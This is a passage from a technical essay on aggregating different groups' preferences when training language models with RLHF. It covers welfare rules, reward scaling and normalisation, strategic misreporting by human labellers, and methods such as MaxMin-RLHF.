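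The main theoretical objection to G is that it is not separable, meaning that the rewards of people whom a decision doesn't affect can change which option scores higher. Suppose a change would raise A from 0.3 to 0.4 and lower B from 0.7 to 0.52 without affecting C. If C has a reward of 0, the change raises G from 0.217 to 0.220. If C has a reward of 1, it lowers G from 0.55 to 0.54. It seems odd that C should matter here. A defender can answer that being badly off is partly relative, so A's claim depends on whether somebody else is doing worse.

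Axioms can narrow the choice of aggregation rule but not settle it. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) derives rank-weighted rules and leximin from different sets of equity principles, assuming that well-being is fully comparable between people. A developer who finds all the principles attractive still has to give one up.

The ordinary Gini function assigns weights by rank alone, so it can't prioritise a group based on circumstances outside the model. Vamplew and colleagues mention an extended version that lets the developer prioritise certain stakeholders.

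### Floors as extra weight

A developer may be happy to maximise the total as long as nobody does too badly. A welfare floor expresses this directly:

maximise w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n, subject to vᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every group i.

A floor of 0.3 for every group rules out P, because group C gets only 0.1. With equal weights, Q then has a higher total than R. Raising the floor to 0.45 also rules out Q, which leaves R.

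Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor is equivalent to a change in the weights. Under their assumption of linear utilities, the policy that maximises the weighted sum subject to floors also maximises

(w₁ + η₁)v₁ + … + (w_n + η_n)v_n,

where each ηᵢ is zero or positive. It can be positive only for people who end up exactly on their floor. The floor therefore acts like extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below it, and everyone else keeps their original weight.

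The result assumes that the developer can mix policies, for example by using P for some prompts and Q for others. The best way to meet a floor of 0.3 is then to use P a third of the time and Q the rest, which gives C exactly 0.3. If A and B each have a weight of 1, this mix corresponds to a weight of 4/3 for C, at which P and Q tie. For a floor of 0.45, the best mix is half Q and half R, and C's weight is 3. Raising the floor by half more than doubles C's weight, which the developer might not notice from the floor alone.

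Where to put the floor is a moral choice in its own right. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several possibilities:

- Nobody does worse than they would if the model chose at random.
- Nobody does worse than under a lottery in which a randomly drawn person decides.
- Nobody suffers a loss larger than a chosen fraction of the most they could have gained.
- Everybody gets at least the max-min value, and the developer maximises the total among the policies that achieve this.

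A floor can also be impossible to meet. No mix of P, Q and R gives group C more than 0.5, so a floor of 0.55 rules out every mix.

Critics can object that floors give absolute priority to anyone below the line and none to anyone just above it, and that a few people with unusual preferences could make everyone else much worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues found some of this in their data on preferences between language-model answers. Floors removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and a small number of people accounted for the loss. A defender can reply that a guarantee is meant to protect people even when this lowers average welfare, and that the extra weights at least show how much welfare is lost. This reply is stronger when the floor protects people from real harm than from answers they find slightly annoying.

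### Average outcomes or each outcome?

Applying a rule to a policy's average rewards instead of to each outcome can change which policy wins. Suppose one answer gives two groups rewards of (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and a compromise gives (0.4, 0.4).

| Policy | Average rewards | Max-min of the averages | Average of max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the first two | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
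| Always the compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Max-min picks the coin flip when applied to averages but the compromise when applied to each outcome, because either result of the flip leaves one group with nothing.

No weighted sum picks the compromise. If the first group has weight w and the second 1 − w, the first two answers score w and 1 − w. One of these is always at least 0.5, while the compromise scores 0.4. The compromise would need to score more than 0.5 for each group before any weights could select it.

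The KL penalty softens this a little. If the starting policy gives all three answers equally often, equal weights with β = 0.1 produce a policy that gives the compromise about 16% of the time and each of the others 42%. Using the smaller entry in each answer's vector as its reward raises the compromise's share to 96%.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, connects this choice to Harsanyi's theorem. Favouring equality requires giving up one of Harsanyi's premises, and the two ways of applying max-min violate different ones.

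Applying the rule to averages keeps the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall, but the overall ranking no longer obeys expected utility theory. Fleurbaey's example is a change in climate that is certain to make the world much more unequal, although nobody knows which regions will lose. If everyone's expected welfare stays the same, the change counts as harmless under this approach, even though every possible outcome counts as a disaster. The same problem arises in the earlier coin flip, where max-min ranks both possible outcomes below the compromise but ranks the flip itself above it.

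Applying the rule to each outcome avoids that inconsistency but can lead to a choice that every group likes less. Here it picks the compromise, even though both groups expect 0.5 from the coin flip and only 0.4 from the compromise.

Fairness can also be a reason to flip a coin. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* discusses a case from the economists Peter Diamond and Mark Machina, in which a parent with two children and one indivisible treat strictly prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to either child. This violates Harsanyi's premises, under which a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either. Fleurbaey answers that if having had a fair chance matters, a child's utility should include it, so that losing a fair toss is better than never having had a chance. A reward model would then need to score how the language model chose an answer as well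 as the answer itself, and ordinary comparisons of text don't capture how an answer was chosen.

To reduce the conflict, Fleurbaey proposes finding, for each outcome, the reward that would be just as good as the actual, unequal rewards if everybody received it, and then averaging these rewards over outcomes. A p-mean already gives this equal reward, because the p-mean of equal rewards is that same reward.

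Developers could easily lose this property by accident if they maximise the average logarithm of the rewards, which ranks outcomes without risk exactly as Nash welfare does and is often easier to work with. Suppose one policy gives every group 0.4 for certain, while another is a gamble with equal chances of giving every group 0.9 or every group 0.1. Neither creates inequality, and every group's expected reward is higher under the gamble. The expected geometric mean also ranks the gamble higher, at 0.5 against 0.4, but the expected logarithm ranks it lower, as equivalent to 0.3 for certain. A drawback of Fleurbaey's proposal is that it makes it harder to evaluate what happens to one part of the population without knowing how everyone else is doing.

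Whether averages are reasonable for a language model depends on how often the same person faces the same choice. They are reasonable for someone who asks for recipes every evening, because the answers that suit that person and those that don't will soon balance out. But a student who asks only once how to pay for college gets one answer, and if it is bad, a good average across other students' questions doesn't make up for it.

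## Can one group's reward be compared with another's, and can reports be trusted?

The choices among P, Q and R so far depended on a reward of 0.5 meaning the same thing for every group. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish an assumption like this. We can observe what people choose and what they give up for it, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who, on hearing utilitarianism explained, replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he thought that evidence could not refute him. He considered it a moral choice to count people as equally capable of happiness.

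The Brahmin was in effect multiplying his own utilities by ten. A developer who adds up rewards from several groups must also choose a multiplier for each group's rewards, and leaving them unscaled means choosing a multiplier of one.

### Rankings alone are not enough

A developer who shares Robbins's doubt might use only the order in which each group ranks the policies. Groups A and B rank P above Q above R, and group C ranks them the other way round. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn such rankings into one overall ranking. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

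- It works for every combination of individual rankings and always produces a consistent order from best to worst.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because it can produce a cycle. If one group ranks P, Q, R, another Q, R, P and a third R, P, Q, then majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. The Borda count inside a pooled reward model fails the third condition, which is why showing people a bad third answer more often could reverse the ranking of two others.

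Park and colleagues mention the theorem as a reason for moving from rankings to numerical rewards. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when utilities measure how strong each person's preferences are, if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. Sen and later Kevin Roberts worked out which rules different kinds of comparison would allow. Their test is to change the numbers in a way that loses no meaningful information and reject any rule whose ranking changes.

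| Meaningful comparisons | Changes that lose no information | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None between groups | Rescale and shift each group's rewards separately | Only letting one group decide |
| Levels: who is worse off | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's rewards | Max-min, leximin |
| Differences: whose gain is larger | Rescale everyone by one factor, shift each group separately | Weighted sums |
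| Levels and differences | Rescale everyone by one factor, shift everyone by one constant | Weighted sums, max-min, leximin, generalised Gini |
| Proportional gains from a true zero | Rescale each group separately, with no shifts | Nash |

Using max-min requires knowing only which group has the lowest reward. Using a sum requires knowing whether group C's loss is larger than group A's gain, but not which group is lowest. Most other p-means require the groups' rewards to share both a unit and a zero. Choosing a welfare function therefore commits the developer to a view about what the rewards measure.

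### What choices between answers leave open

Suppose people in group g value an answer y at u_g(y), and pick y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(β_g(u_g(y₁) − u_g(y₂))). The factor β_g measures how reliably the group's choices follow its values. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices recovers

r_g(y) = β_g · u_g(y) + c_g,

where the constant c_g is arbitrary. The data fix the product of β_g and u_g but neither of them separately. Without further assumptions, ordinary comparisons therefore put the developer in the first row of the table.

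Suppose two groups both value one answer exactly 1 more than another. Members of the first group have β = 2 and pick the better answer 88% of the time, while those in the second have β = 0.5 and pick it 62% of the time, perhaps because they are reading in a second language or hurrying through badly paid work. The fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5, so in a plain sum the second group has a quarter of the first group's influence.

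Disagreement within a group also shrinks the group's fitted gaps, as it does when a developer pools everybody's choices. If 60% of a group have a gap of +4 and 40% have −4, the fitted gap is 0.39, although the average gap is 0.8.

Gölz and colleagues can use average utility because they give everyone the same β and utilities between 0 and 1. They note that, with many comparisons from one person, fitting would then recover that person's utilities up to an additive constant. A common β makes differences in utility comparable across people, which is enough to compare options by total utility. It also means that anyone who answers erratically for reasons other than weak preferences counts for less.

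Asking people the same question twice shows how often they contradict themselves, but not why. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, 23% of the comparisons repeat an earlier question, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the repeats. Someone who contradicts themselves may find the two patients nearly equal, or may strongly prefer one and have misread the screen.

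In the three-policy example, changing the scale or zero point of group C's rewards is enough to change the winner:

| Change to C's rewards | Sum | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Multiply by 4 | R | Q | Q |
| Add 1 | P | P | P |

Multiplying C's rewards by 4 gives 0.4, 1.6 and 2.0 for P, Q and R. The sums become 2.1, 2.9 and 3.0, so R now has a higher sum than P. The lowest group rewards become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so max-min switches from R to Q, which is worse for C. Nash welfare rises by the same factor for all three policies, so it still selects Q.

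Adding 1 gives C rewards of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.5. Every sum rises by 1, so P still has the highest. But C is no longer the worst-off group under any policy. The worst-off group is now B, or A and B together, and max-min chooses P. Nash also now chooses P, because the products are 0.79, 0.59 and 0.38. All of these rewards are compatible with the same choices by C's members, provided that the developer divides β by 4 when multiplying the rewards by 4.

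Sen suggested that comparisons could be partial, so that we know roughly how two people's scales relate without knowing exactly. If k is the factor that puts C on the same scale as the others, P has the highest sum when k is below 4/3, Q when it is between 4/3 and 3, and R when it is above 3. A developer who is confident that C's scale is right to within 25% can choose P. One who thinks it could be off by a factor of two in either direction can't decide between P and Q but can still rule out R. Reporting these thresholds seems more honest than picking one scale and not mentioning the others.

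### Putting everyone on the same scale

Developers can also normalise each group's rewards, converting them to a standard scale before combining them. In a weighted sum, dividing a group's rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing its weight by that number, so choosing a normalisation method also means choosing weights.

The most intuitive way to normalise rewards is to give every group the same range, so the developer sets each group's worst policy to 0 and its best to 1. According to Gölz and colleagues, earlier work on distortion avoided infinite losses by assuming either this convention, called unit-range, or unit-sum, in which each person's utilities add up to 1. In the three-policy example, the ranges are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C, so a unit of B's original reward counts a third more than a unit of A's or C's. The normalised sums are 2.00 for P, 1.58 for Q and 1.00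 for R.

Now suppose the developer adds a fourth policy that nobody would choose, with rewards (0, 0, 0.1). It widens A's range to 0.9 and B's to 0.8, which more than halves their weights, and leaves C's range unchanged. The sums become 2.00 for P, 2.28 for Q and 2.18 for R, so Q wins. This violates Arrow's third condition and gives whoever draws up the list of candidates some control over the result.

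A developer can also equalise the variances by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Extreme policies then matter a little less, but the method makes much the same moral assumption, that every group feels equally strongly about the candidates as a whole. Suppose one group gives three answers rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The plain sums are 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first answer wins. After the developer equalises the variances, each unit of the second group's reward counts 5.3 times as much as a unit of the first's, and the second answer wins. If the second group really does care less, its mild preference has overridden the first group's strong one.

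The same problem arises when the rewards don't represent groups of people. GRPO, a common training method, has the model make several attempts at one prompt and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average. If the reward has several components, the obvious approach is to add them before scoring. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music notation into programs, points out that components with high variance can then dominate, even when the others have substantial weight. *GDPO* (2026) instead standardises the components separately before adding them, and reports better results on both the format and the correctness of a model's calls to software tools.

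*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from Alibaba on an agent that plans tasks on mobile phones, objects that this changes each component's effective weight and can change which attempt ranks highest. It also describes a hidden weight in the usual approach, which divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Part of the agent's training uses a reward of 1 for success minus λ times the cost of the attempt. Once every attempt at a task succeeds, only cost varies, so the standard deviation of the total is λ times the standard deviation of cost, and dividing by it cancels λ almost exactly. Setting λ to 0.05 instead of 0.1 would then give nearly the same training signal, and small savings in cost would count about as much as the difference between success and failure did earlier.

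Alibaba's engineers keep the combined reward but don't let the divisor fall below √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate at which cost starts to count. At p = 0.8, the minimum is 0.4. The same cancellation could occur in a reward that combines several people's rewards. If A and B were indifferent among the sampled answers to a prompt, a weight of 0.1 on C's reward would nearly cancel out, and that prompt would affect the model as strongly as one on which everybody had strong views.

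The developer can set each group's zero at the starting policy by subtracting the reward the group gets from the model before training. Rewards then measure gains, which fixes their shift but not their scale. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B 0.4 each and gives C 0. The products of the gains are 0.020 for P, 0.024 for Q and 0.005 for R, so Nash welfare picks Q. If the starting policy had given C −0.5 instead, the products would be 0.120, 0.054 and 0.010, and P would win. This is because Nash welfare depends on proportional gains, and compared with −0.5 even P is a large gain for C. The worse a group fared under the starting policy, the less this rule protects it, which is hard to defend unless the starting point was fair.

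The remaining repair is to ask everyone to use the same rating scale, such as PRISM's slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ratings carry information about the strength of preferences that single choices lack. But if one group's ratings range from 0 to 100 and another's from 40 to 60, either the second group cares less or its members are reluctant to use extreme words. Treating the ratings as comparable assumes that the second group cares less, while stretching them to equal ranges assumes that its members are reluctant to use extreme words. Whitfill and Slocum used money in their judgments of how much a better answer was worth. Money has a common unit, but a given sum means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

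Developers can still defend normalising as a rule about fair influence. Equal ranges can express the principle that everyone should have a similar say over the available options, and some people would accept that principle even if they knew that feelings differed in strength. But developers shouldn't present the result as a measurement of welfare.

### When exaggeration pays

A scale that lets people report strong preferences also lets them exaggerate. Suppose the developer asks each group to report its rewards and picks the policy with the largest total. If group C multiplies its true rewards by 4, R wins instead of P, and C gets 0.5 instead of 0.1. If A and B also multiply theirs by 4, P wins again, but the developer can no longer tell from the reports how much any group cares.

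Under max-min, A can gain from a different lie. With honest reports, max-min picks R, which gives A 0.5. If A claims that R is worth nothing to it, the lowest reported entries become 0.1, 0.4 and 0, so max-min picks Q and A gets 0.7.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences when rewards are learned from features of the answers. In their example, answer a scores 0.5 on each of two features, while answer b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. Honest reports give a total of 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the developer chooses a. If the first labeller claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for a falls to 0.5. The developer then chooses b,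 and the first labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A single labeller can do much more damage than this. In another of their constructions, every labeller but one wants answer a. The last labeller slightly prefers b, which has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If that labeller claims to care about the feature as strongly as the method allows, the method chooses b and average welfare falls almost to zero.

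Annotators who only pick between two answers can still exaggerate a preference by picking one answer more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy and the reward is pooled, someone always benefits from overstating the strength of their preferences, and a larger overstatement always benefits them more. In the earlier example of a mild 70% majority and a strong 30% minority, answer a's fitted lead would grow from 0.07 to 0.87 if the majority picked it every time. The minority could do little to offset this, because its members already pick b almost every time.

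How often annotators do this is a separate question. Paid annotators may not know or care how a developer will use their labels, and one person among thousands has little influence. An organised campaign has more motive and more influence, particularly if the developer has promised to treat the labels as votes.

### Voting on one query at a time

Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. A method that always gives the same answer would meet this requirement, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also require unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same preferences, the method must choose what is best by those preferences.

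They show that voting query by query meets both requirements. For each query with two possible answers, every person votes for the answer they prefer, and a rule turns the votes into a probability of giving each answer. The rule can be a simple majority, a two-thirds requirement or something else, and it can differ between queries. The only conditions are that an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely, and that a unanimous vote wins.

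In the proof, a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query affects only that query. Voting for the answer they like less can't make the one they prefer more likely, so on each query an honest vote is at least as good as a dishonest one. People can't exaggerate, because a vote records only which answer they chose. The result assumes that utilities are linear in the features of answers, and that the developer knows everyone's preferences well enough to work out their votes. It also assumes that people act alone, since two people who each care about a query that hardly matters to the other could gain by trading votes.

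A random dictatorship is the special case in which an answer's probability equals its share of the votes, weighted if the developer has given people different chances of being drawn. The developer must fix those chances before anyone reports their preferences. The developer doesn't need to run a lottery when the model is in use, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Pooled RLHF approaches the same rule under the conditions described earlier.

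In the three-policy example, if we apply the lottery to whole policies, a randomly drawn user picks P 90% of the time and R 10% of the time. The groups can expect (0.86, 0.77, 0.14). No user picks the compromise Q, because it is nobody's favourite.

There is no limit to how much welfare the lottery can lose. An example with 100 people shows the main idea of the proof. Two queries come up equally often, each with answers a and b. One person cares intensely about getting a on both, and the other 99 mildly prefer b.

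| | Gain from a over b on query 1 | Gain from a over b on query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Each of the other 99 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Total | 10 | −10 |

The best policy gives *a* on query 1 and *b* on query 2, for a total gain of 10 over tossing a coin on each. The lottery gives *a* on each query 1% of the time. Compared with the coin, it loses 4.9 on the first query and gains 4.9 on the second, for a total gain of zero. The large opposing stakes nearly cancel, leaving a small difference between the queries that doesn't show in anybody's votes. Majority rule also gains nothing over the coin, nor does any other rule that treats the two queries alike. The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues covers the lottery whatever chances the developer fixes in advance.

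Kleine Buening and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for strategyproof methods in general. With k labellers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, even if it uses chance. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule without chance must always follow one fixed voter, a dictator, when there are three or more possible winners. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but the dictator's favourite is worth only about 1. Voting query by query isn't a dictatorship, because it splits the decision into choices between two answers, but it can still lose all of the achievable welfare, as in the 100-person example.

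Actual losses are smaller. In four datasets of human choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues find that a random dictatorship loses 15.7% of the best achievable welfare for kidney allocation, 26.0% for language-model answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss is larger where opinion is more evenly divided. On kidneys and food, people's preferences mostly point in the same direction but differ in strength. But the researchers again infer strength from how consistently people choose, so the calculated loss from ignoring it depends on a measure that has the problem Robbins raised.

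### Medians and payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive for labellers to lie in order to keep more welfare. Their learner, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each labeller's choices by maximum likelihood. For each feature of the answers, it takes the median of the labellers' weights. To allow for estimation error, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

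A median is less sensitive to exaggeration than an average. If three labellers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, and it stays there if the third labeller claims 9. The average would rise from 0.47 to 3.17. The third labeller could move the median only by reporting less than 0.3, which would move it further from 0.9.

This reasoning treats each feature separately, so the method assumes that policies can raise or lower the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The assumption would fail if, say, more detailed answers were always longer. When it holds, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Some incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can push a feature's median across zero and reverse whether the policy raises or lowers that feature.

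With exact estimates, the learner comes close to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad, because the best policy pushes every feature to its limit in the direction of the median weight's sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the learner approaches the best average welfare as labellers and comparisons increase, provided the number of comparisons grows fast enough. Their proof relies on the median weight settling near the average weight, which is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically but doesn't hold in general. If 70% of people have a weight of +1 and 30% have −4, the median stays at +1 and the average at −0.5, no matter how many people the developer asks. The method would then push the feature in the wrong direction for average welfare, even while protecting the result from liars.

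The alternative is to make people worse off if they misreport. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey work that treats strategic feedback as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to give self-interested people a reason to be honest. Park and colleagues apply its best-known method, which charges each person for the harm their report does to everyone else.

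In their set-up, each labeller reports a probability for every answer instead of picking one. They give an example of why labellers need an incentive to report honestly. One labeller thinks the first of two answers should get 60%, and all the others think 20%. A cautious rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the first answer a third. By reporting about 87% instead of 60%, the lone labeller can raise the result to 60%.

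Park and colleagues' mechanism chooses the distribution p that minimises the total distance d(P₁, p) + … + d(P_N, p) from the reports P₁ to P_N. Labeller i then pays

cᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, p) − min_q Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, q),

which is how much further the others end up from the result than they would have been without i.

Suppose three labellers want to give the first answer 20%, 20% and 60%, and dissatisfaction is the squared difference between what a labeller wants and the result. If all three report honestly, the result is 33.3%. The third labeller's dissatisfaction is then 0.071 and their charge is 0.036, for a total of 0.107. If they reported 100% instead, the result would rise to 46.7% and their dissatisfaction would fall to 0.018, but their charge would rise to 0.142, for a total of 0.160. Honest reporting gives each labeller the lowest total whatever the others report, and when everyone is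 honest, the result minimises the group's total dissatisfaction.

Charging annotators would be unusual. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do it through taxes, or a company through adjustments to pay, while Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The mechanism also assumes that money matters equally to everyone, so a rich labeller would find it easier to pay for influence than the theory allows. It also uses the same distance function to measure everyone's dissatisfaction. A tenant whose home depends on an answer and a bystander with a passing opinion count the same if they report the same probabilities, so the mechanism elicits honest opinions from both but doesn't measure how much either has at stake.

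## What happens when models are trained with these rules?

Researchers who train one policy on several groups' rewards usually estimate a reward for each group, combine the estimates with a welfare function, optimise the policy, and then measure how well it serves each group.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Estimate | A group with few or careless labels gets an inaccurate reward. If the developer has to infer who belongs together, some people may end up in the wrong group. |
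| Combine | Separately fitted rewards share no zero or scale, so the group with the lowest number may not be the worst off. |
| Optimise | Some rules are much harder to optimise than a weighted sum, and training can amplify errors in whichever reward counts most. |
| Measure | A gain for the worst-off group may be chance, and an average can hide a loss. |

### MaxMin-RLHF

The MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues is an early example of the whole procedure. It needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which group that person belongs to. The developer fixes the number of groups, and an algorithm called expectation–maximisation repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

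1. Put each person in the group whose reward model gives their choices the highest probability.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the choices of the people now in it.

The method then looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

Each training step calculates which group has the lowest score under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Each update is ordinary RLHF with all the weight on one group, though that group can change from step to step. But because each fitted reward has an arbitrary zero, one group could keep getting priority by accident.

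Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the film reviews from their demonstration against pooled rewards. The majority group, whose choices made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier. The minority chose only by length and preferred shorter reviews. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

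The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following written descriptions of what each group wanted. The test covered three pairs of groups, with 30 simulated users per group for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth iteration, the algorithm had put every user in the right group.

A single reward model predicted the minority's choices poorly once one group outnumbered the other. With equal numbers in the first pair, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. With ten majority users for each minority user, these figures were 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

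The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The ratios give the mix of users the single reward was based on.

| Pair and group | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, majority | 55.11% | 56.00% | 57.50% |
| First pair, minority | 45.08% | 51.97% | 60.00% |
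| Second pair, majority | 53.96% | 53.73% | 54.50% |
| Second pair, minority | 45.98% | 54.00% | 56.00% |
| Third pair, majority | 56.00% | 55.85% | 57.78% |
| Third pair, minority | 45.00% | 52.62% | 55.56% |

Compared with the 10:1 single reward, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10.0 to 14.9 points and the majority's by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ratios of 2:1 and 6:1. Across these tests, protecting the minority did not lower the majority's win rate on average. In three of the twelve single-reward runs, the majority did better than it did under MaxMin-RLHF, but never by more than about a point.

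The 10:1 comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the two group rewards to evenly divided users, so the comparison changes the data as well as the training method. Against the 1:1 single reward, the second group gains 8.0 points in the first pair but only 2.0 and 2.9 in the others. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, and a win rate based on 50 independent judgments has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The minority's losses under the 10:1 reward are more believable because they appear in all three pairs.

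### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to a neglected minority, but a small minority also has the least reliable reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority's share of the data fell, the model served it worse and fell well short of a policy trained on the minority's true reward. The minority reached rough parity with the majority only when it made up roughly 20% of the data.

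The explanation is mostly statistical. When each group has its own reward model, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of its number of comparisons. A group with a tenth as many comparisons as another therefore has a bound about three times as large. Training then concentrates on the reward with the largest errors, and may produce responses that score highly on the minority's faulty reward model but that the minority doesn't prefer.

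Noisy labels may cause a related problem. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own best policy is most spread out over different answers. A group's policy can be spread out because its members have weak preferences, but careless labelling would have the same effect by flattening the group's fitted reward. In that case, max-min would give priority to the group with the worst labels, even if the model served its members well.

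They address this by letting groups learn from one another's data. They write each group's reward as a mixture of traits that all groups share, such as a liking for clear answers. They estimate the traits from everyone's comparisons and the mixture from the group's own. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The method seems likely to help least when a minority cares about something that nobody else does, because other people's comparisons then provide little information about it.

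### Does the welfare function change how much data is needed?

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt one practical argument for preferring the average to max-min, that the average needs less data. The paper studies "multi-party RLHF", in which the developer knows which party made each comparison, learns a reward for each party, and trains one policy for all of them. As in Mukherjee and colleagues' method, the parties' rewards share an underlying structure.

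Their method doesn't rely on the best estimate of each reward. It works out a range of rewards that are consistent with the data and judges every policy by the least favourable ones in that range. A policy that looks good only because the data say little about it therefore gets a low score. With high probability, the welfare lost compared with the best possible policy is at most a constant times

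C* · √[(r² + d · r² · log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features, and r is the number of shared directions along which rewards vary. The guarantee fails with probability δ, and C* is large when the data poorly cover the answers the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Adding parties shrinks the middle term, because each party helps estimate the shared structure.

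Zhong and colleagues prove the same statistical rate for Nash welfare, the average and max-min. This suggests that the choice between these rules depends more on moral grounds than statistical ones.

The three-policy example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the developer misjudges group C's reward under Q, which is really 0.4. An overestimate of slightly more than 0.1 changes the plain sum's choice from P to Q and max-min's from R to Q. An underestimate of slightly more than 0.1 changes Nash's choice from Q to R. All three rules are therefore about equally sensitive to errors in this estimate. With population weights, the sum's choice would remain P unless the overestimate exceeded 1.5. So giving a small group equal weight makes the decision depend on its data, even under a utilitarian rule. Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally, and when some parties supply fewer comparisons,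 the smallest number of comparisons replaces n.

Rules with equal rates can still differ in difficulty, since the bound leaves out constant factors. Mukherjee and colleagues also find that max-min needs extra samples in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures the smallest gap between groups in how spread out their best policies are, so halving that gap multiplies the extra samples by sixteen. The two results may be compatible, because when two groups are nearly equal, it is hard to tell which is worse off, but confusing them reduces welfare only slightly.

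Choosing where to set zero on the reward scale is also a moral choice. Nash welfare depends on it, so Zhong and colleagues' guarantees apply only once somebody has chosen a constant to add to every reward.

Their simulations had 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers. The minimum number of comparisons from each party ranged from 150 to 3,000 across runs. Learning the rewards jointly gave higher Nash welfare than learning each one separately. It also gave higher Nash welfare than pooling, however much data there was. The policy trained for Nash welfare also produced higher average welfare than the pooled policy, and higher welfare for the worst-off party.

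Keeping the parties separate doesn't always help a utilitarian, though. In another of their examples, two equally large parties each value their own favourite answer at 1, the other party's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.5. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so they can't identify the compromise. With separate rewards, Nash and max-min choose it, but all three answers have the same total, so a utilitarian still has no reason to prefer one.

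### Moving towards a target

Since a non-linear rule applied to average rewards generally gives no per-answer score to train on, Xiong and Singh replace one non-linear problem with a series of weighted sums. The developer chooses a target c and accepts every reward vector whose weighted p-mean is at least c. These vectors form the target set. The method then tries to move the policy's average reward vector, less the KL penalty, into the set:

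1. Find the best policy for the current weights, starting with equal ones.
2. Average its reward vector with those from earlier rounds.
3. Find the point of the target set closest to this average, and use the direction towards it as the next set of weights.

The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from every round.

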